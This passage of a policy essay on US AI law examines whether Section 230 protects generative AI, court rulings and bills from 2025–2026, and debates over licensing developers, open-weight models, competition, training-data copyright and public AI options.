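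The restaurant comparison works for people with real injuries but less well for baseless claims, because a user can provoke a chatbot into a false statement and then sue over it. Bergmayer was open to reconsidering his position if the benefits of language models became apparent and frivolous lawsuits were holding the models back. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT seemed mostly "like a fun toy". Few people would describe such models that way today, so the question he put off is now worth considering.

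### The case for protection

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* presents the opposing argument, relying on older cases about search engines. Courts have applied Section 230 to the summaries Google generates under its search results, because the information comes from other websites, and to autocomplete, which predicts what a user is about to type. In a case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, the court held that a service loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site could be sued over menus that asked users for discriminatory preferences, but not over a blank comment box. On this view, ChatGPT resembles the blank box because it produces nothing until a user types a request and draws its answers from text other people wrote.

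The piece also argues on practical grounds that many independent developers offer similar products and could not survive a flood of lawsuits. It adds that making companies liable might even discourage them from building safeguards, because they will never be perfect.

The search-engine comparison is weakest when a model makes something up. A search summary reflects a page that somebody wrote, but no website or court had recorded the applicant's eviction, and the landlord did not ask for a false report. The comparison is more persuasive when a model repeats a source word for word or a user asks for a defamatory statement. Jess Miers, who wrote the piece, conceded in its comments section that the argument from remixed content "isn't the strongest". Miers preferred the argument that the user creates the output by writing the prompt.

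### The courts in 2026

A federal judge in California came close to Bergmayer's position in March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors said fraudulent advertisements on Facebook had lured them into buying Chinese penny stocks, and that Meta's AI tools had written some of the text. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers may have inspired the language, it was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

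*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers what a model copies from others but not what it newly generates. The ruling is limited because the judge assumed at that stage that the investors' allegations were true, and because the case concerned an advertising tool, not a chatbot. The investors also lost in June. The judge held that if Meta had helped write the false statements, their claim was really a securities claim, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

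Other courts may follow the March ruling. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says judges are increasingly reluctant to dismiss suits early when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content. Commentators still disagree about how settled it is whether Section 230 covers generative AI services. An article in Tech Policy Press treats it as generally acknowledged that it does not, while Reason calls the question "hotly debated".

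On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge expected new questions to arise but relied on ordinary defamation precedents for now. Lewis had similarly recommended starting with existing law.

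In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case unrelated to AI that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warned that services large and small would find it harder to end lawsuits early. This strengthens Perault's point about small companies, since even a developer who would win on appeal may have to pay to litigate the whole case first.

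### Congress in 2026

Congress could settle the question by passing a short law. Senator Hawley introduced a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to Fortune (2025).

Several later proposals go beyond AI. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal Section 230 entirely. Senator Marsha Blackburn included repeal, delayed by two years, in a draft AI bill in March 2026. Her draft would also require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent foreseeable harm to users (Roll Call, 2026). Only this duty of care resembles what Public Knowledge asked for. Bergmayer considers Section 230 a good law that protects free expression. If it never covered generative AI, repealing it would mainly increase liability for websites that host other people's posts.

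More drafts followed in the autumn. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. At the start of December, it was still unclear what form the new Congress's AI legislation would take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

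## Licensing, competition and publicly owned AI

Developer licensing would let the government stop a company from releasing an AI model, whereas a lawsuit can make the company pay after the model has hurt someone. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to senators a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also wanted companies to test their models before release and publish the results. Under registration, the government only learns that a model exists, while a licensing agency can block its release.

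Nine days later, Microsoft published its own plan in *Governing AI* (2023), by its president, Brad Smith. According to Fortune (2023), the company wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. Developers would have to know who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reported that Smith thought a new agency should define which models need a licence and learn about their testing before deployment. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* also backed a licensing regime that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

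### Feld's objection

In his June 2023 post for Public Knowledge, Feld wrote that licensing regimes designed for general tools that imitate people "will shut out all but the largest companies". He was discussing medicine, where he wanted universities and researchers to be able to build specialised tools. He feared that rules written with ChatGPT in mind would burden someone building a model to analyse tumours. He did not argue that a rival to OpenAI should be free to release a comparable model without permission.

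Feld gave no figures and did not spell out the reasoning. The full argument needs four premises, and only some of them are Public Knowledge's own:

1. A licence has costs that don't shrink with the size of the developer. This is a reconstruction, since Feld mentions only "unrealistic and unnecessary burdens".
2. Small developers are less able to bear those costs. Public Knowledge has said this about regulation in general. In March 2024, Garcia and colleagues wrote that unclear rules hurt people with few resources most, while large companies may exploit the uncertainty.
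3. Lawmakers will model the conditions on today's largest systems. This is Feld's premise. He thought proposals like OpenAI's assumed "vast networks maintained by multibillion dollar companies".
4. Small developers will give up or never start, and the public will lose the benefits of competition. Garcia and colleagues say that entrenched markets are less accountable and less innovative, but the step from licence costs to lost competitors is reconstructed.

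OpenAI's practices lend some support to the first three. Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, says the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. If a licence required the same, a start-up would have to pay its staff for half a year with nothing to sell. Altman also says that OpenAI offers its most capable models only through its own services, which lets it watch for misuse. Microsoft's customer checks depend on a similar arrangement. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor for misuse or check customers in this way, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. Licence conditions that required these measures would exclude open models, even those made by a company as large as Meta.

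The argument is weaker on whether licensing would apply to small developers. Altman wanted licences only above a threshold, and a hospital's tumour model would fall far below any threshold meant for GPT-4's successors. Feld's warning is a good reason to draft a licensing law carefully, but it does not refute Altman's proposal.

Public Knowledge wrote little else on the subject. No title on its dated list of AI posts, filings and interviews mentions developer licensing, and neither of its main filings in the summer of 2023 discusses it. The list includes a February 2024 post on competition, *Challenging Big Tech in the Age of AI*, but Garcia and colleagues cite it for a different point, that open models make new companies less dependent on cloud providers.

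### A regulator without licences

Seventeen days before Feld's post, Garcia's filing to NTIA had cited support from OpenAI and Microsoft as a reason to create an expert AI regulator. His evidence for OpenAI's view was a news report on the hearing where Altman proposed licensing. Public Knowledge was citing the companies' support for an agency while one of its staff objected to licensing, the main job they wanted the agency to do.

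The two positions are compatible, since an agency can make and enforce rules without deciding who may enter the market. But the companies' support doesn't show that they would welcome such an agency. Their support also faded. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

Garcia proposed to address the worry about burdens through forbearance, a regulator's power to decide not to apply a rule. The FCC has this power over parts of telecommunications law. Garcia thought an AI agency could use it to balance the interests of early incumbents and new entrants. For example, the agency might excuse a university laboratory from a reporting duty that it enforces against Google.

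Forbearance works better for ordinary duties than for licences, because a developer can carry on if an agency never enforces a pointless reporting rule but can't start if the agency never processes its licence application. Large companies can also ask for forbearance, and they have more lawyers to do it than smaller ones.

### The case for licensing

The best argument for licensing is that punishment comes too late for some harms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers of the most dangerous models should need a licence before wide deployment, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. The paper also considered a licence for development, because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. To get this licence, a developer might have to protect the model from theft, keep a register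 of incidents and assess the risks before each training run. American regulators already control some research in this way, including test flights of experimental aircraft and work on dangerous pathogens.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of Feld's objection. They thought licences could be excessive for the AI of 2023, and would be justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They admitted that regulation can make incumbents more powerful, and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. A high threshold for licensing would also help, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to apply for a licence. Models have become far more capable since then, so their judgement about 2023 systems does not settle whether today's systems need licences.

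Keeping the threshold in the right place is difficult. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 processors for 60 days, which would cost about $0.8 million at the lowest rental price they list and $2.3 million at the highest.

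If a law required a licence for any model as capable as GPT-4, it would burden more of the small developers Feld was worried about as training got cheaper. If the threshold were an amount of computing power instead, developers could build equally dangerous models below it as their methods improved. Either threshold would need continual updating. In March 2024, Garcia and colleagues also pointed out that small models were already rivalling the largest ones, so size might not remain a useful basis for regulation.

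Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that governments could enforce licensing. Malicious developers would ignore it, and catching them would take intrusive monitoring of data centres and unusual international cooperation. They thought a threshold would gain a few years at most. That could still be worthwhile if hospitals and banks used the time to improve their defences.

They also argued that licensing could make AI less safe by concentrating the market. If thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer uses the same hiring tool, a candidate it misjudges may be unable to get a job anywhere.

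### Wheeler's experience with licences

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing AI in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). He wrote that broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry got these expectations weakened or removed, and the licences ended up protecting the companies that held them. He also expected people to get round AI licensing with open models, as pirate broadcasters get round FCC licensing with equipment as basic as a laptop and a transmitter.

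Broadcasting is an imperfect comparison. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the FCC has to limit who can use each frequency, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that met its conditions.

Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted to keep the agency and the safety standards, apply the standards to everyone, and drop the licences, which is close to Public Knowledge's position. His model was the FCC's limits on radio signals from electronic devices, which applied even to a talking Elmo toy. But manufacturers must show that these devices comply before selling them, so his approach can also involve a check before release.

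Licensing faces practical and legal problems too. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if the government simply copied it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection, though not enough to rule out regulation. Constitutional due process would also require the government to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

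### What the states chose

California and New York chose disclosure over licensing. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, sets similar duties for large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

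California's revenue threshold resembles what Garcia and colleagues recommended in March 2024. They wanted rules to vary with a developer's computing power, the size of the company deploying the model and whether the work is commercial. This approach spares small developers, but it includes no licence that officials could withhold if a developer's safety framework alarmed them.

In March 2025 Public Knowledge itself had asked for less, when Garcia sought voluntary transparency standards from the Trump administration.

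### Protecting open-weight models

Much of Public Knowledge's programme is meant to make it easier for new companies to compete. Open-weight models are central to this because few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. A start-up can skip that training, which is the most expensive stage, by adapting a free model.

Garcia and colleagues supported the idea with the 1956 settlement of an antitrust case against the Bell telephone system. Bell had to license 7,820 patents for free, and the companies that built new products on them were mostly small and young. But a study they cited found that such licensing doesn't work when the dominant company has other ways to shut out rivals. The settlement also barred Bell from industries outside telecommunications, so it couldn't crowd out companies that used its patents in those industries. Google and Microsoft sell both AI products and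 the computing power that many of their competitors need.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of a reasoning model, R1, that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A newcomer could evidently come close to the leaders, and others could build on its work. An American licensing requirement would not stop a foreign developer like DeepSeek from publishing a model online. Free weights do not, however, create competition in hardware. Panellists at a Department of Justice workshop found such competition lacking, though they also discussed the benefits of open models. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that dominant technology companies also reduce competition by buying start-ups, hiring away their staff and forming partnerships that work like mergers.

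On safety, Garcia and colleagues asked regulators to look at marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools. People can already fake photographs with Photoshop, for example. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) uses the same test. After receiving 332 comments, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

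NTIA was more direct than Public Knowledge about the drawbacks of open models. Users can remove a model's safeguards with further training, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. The agency also acknowledged that evidence that a model is dangerous might appear only after someone has released it. Marginal risk is therefore a good test for familiar harms, but relying on it for new capabilities is risky because nobody can undo the first release.

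Garcia and colleagues also wanted extra duties for companies that keep their models closed, because outsiders can't inspect those models. They didn't consider a model fully open if its developer released only the weights, which they compared to giving away a finished program without its source code. They asked developers to share training code, documentation and information about data as well.

### A certificate that resembles a licence

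The March 2024 filing also makes a proposal that is hard to reconcile with Feld's objection. Software companies usually disclaim liability in their terms of use, and Garcia and colleagues wanted a stricter standard for AI developers. An open model that passed official tests before release would be treated roughly as leniently as ordinary software. A developer that skipped the tests would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, meaning it would have to pay for them even if it had not been careless. The filing compares this scheme to safety standards for cars and medicines.

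Certification would be optional, but a small team might have little choice. If three researchers released an uncertified model and strangers used it to defraud thousands of people, the researchers could owe more than they will ever earn if a court considered the fraud foreseeable. To avoid that risk, they would probably pay for certification or keep the model to themselves. Public Knowledge could reduce the problem by asking the government to test small developers' models for free, much as Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for licence applicants.

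### Competition rules and technical standards

In July 2023 Garcia and colleagues worried that a cloud company might refuse to rent computing power to an AI start-up unless the start-up gave it a stake in the business. They also wanted non-discrimination rules like those in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Chatbots make such rules more relevant, because a shopper who asks for the best headphones can't easily tell whether the developer has tuned the answer to favour its own store.

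That December, Public Knowledge and ten other groups told the White House that President Biden's executive order did too little about competition. In their letter, published by Tech Oversight (2023), they noted that five large technology companies had bought 73 AI start-ups by May 2023, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon held stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. The groups suggested exploring structural separation, which could stop a company from owning both a cloud service and an AI developer that depends on it. This would remove one source of favouritism, but it could also cut off money that helped OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google.

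Large companies can also gain an advantage through technical standards. Public Knowledge warned in a February 2024 filing to NIST that they might dominate the standards process to "hedge out competitors". A standard written for developers with dedicated security teams would do this without mentioning company size. Wheeler had more confidence in standards that industry helps to write, and cited the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers created. But he wanted government and civil society involved in deciding how AI may affect people.

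### Paying for training data

Feld counted content licensing among the rules that assume AI developers are very large companies. If developers had to pay for every copyrighted work they train on, Google could absorb the cost more easily than a university. In July 2023, Garcia and colleagues wrote that most such training was probably fair use, which allows some copying without permission, though this would depend on the facts of each case.

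They also doubted that copyright was a good way to protect creative workers' jobs. A few large publishers and studios buy much of this work, which gives them power to hold down pay. Garcia and colleagues preferred tools that let creators keep their work out of training data, and union contracts like the one Hollywood writers were then striking for.

Federal judges partly supported this view in June 2025, when Anthropic and Meta each won rulings that training on the books at issue was fair use. However, the judge in Meta's case warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other circumstances. Anthropic still faced claims over pirated copies it had kept, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle them. Few start-ups could pay that much, though they could avoid the same claim by not using pirated books.

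The worry about small developers is a stronger argument against some forms of payment than others. For example, Congress could set royalties as a share of revenue, so a university whose model earned no revenue would owe nothing.

### Public computing and a public model

Garcia's June 2023 filing supported a National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers and students shared computing power, data and training. The task force behind the plan suggested housing it at the National Science Foundation. Garcia preferred the expert AI regulator, so that the government could enforce ethical standards on the research it paid for. But the regulator would then judge models it had helped to create, and researchers might hesitate to criticise an agency that controlled their computing time.

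The science foundation began a pilot in January 2024. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Such programmes can help universities study AI and build specialised models, but they are small compared with private investment. The task force estimated that the national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in the month the task force reported.

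In July 2023 Garcia and colleagues asked the government to consider a public option for AI that everyone could use, partly to give people an independent source of information. The companies that make chatbots decide how to handle controversial topics and which views to favour, and the public mostly has to trust the companies' account of those decisions.

The same problem could be worse with a government model. An administration might change how the model answers questions about the president, and putting an independent commission in charge would offer less protection after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling. Publishing the model's instructions and every change to them would at least make interference easier to spot.

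Public institutions can build such a model. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training code and details of its data. Apertus did not match the best commercial models, so it is weak evidence that a public option would put pressure on OpenAI or Google. A court or library might still choose a less capable model if it could check how the developers had built it.
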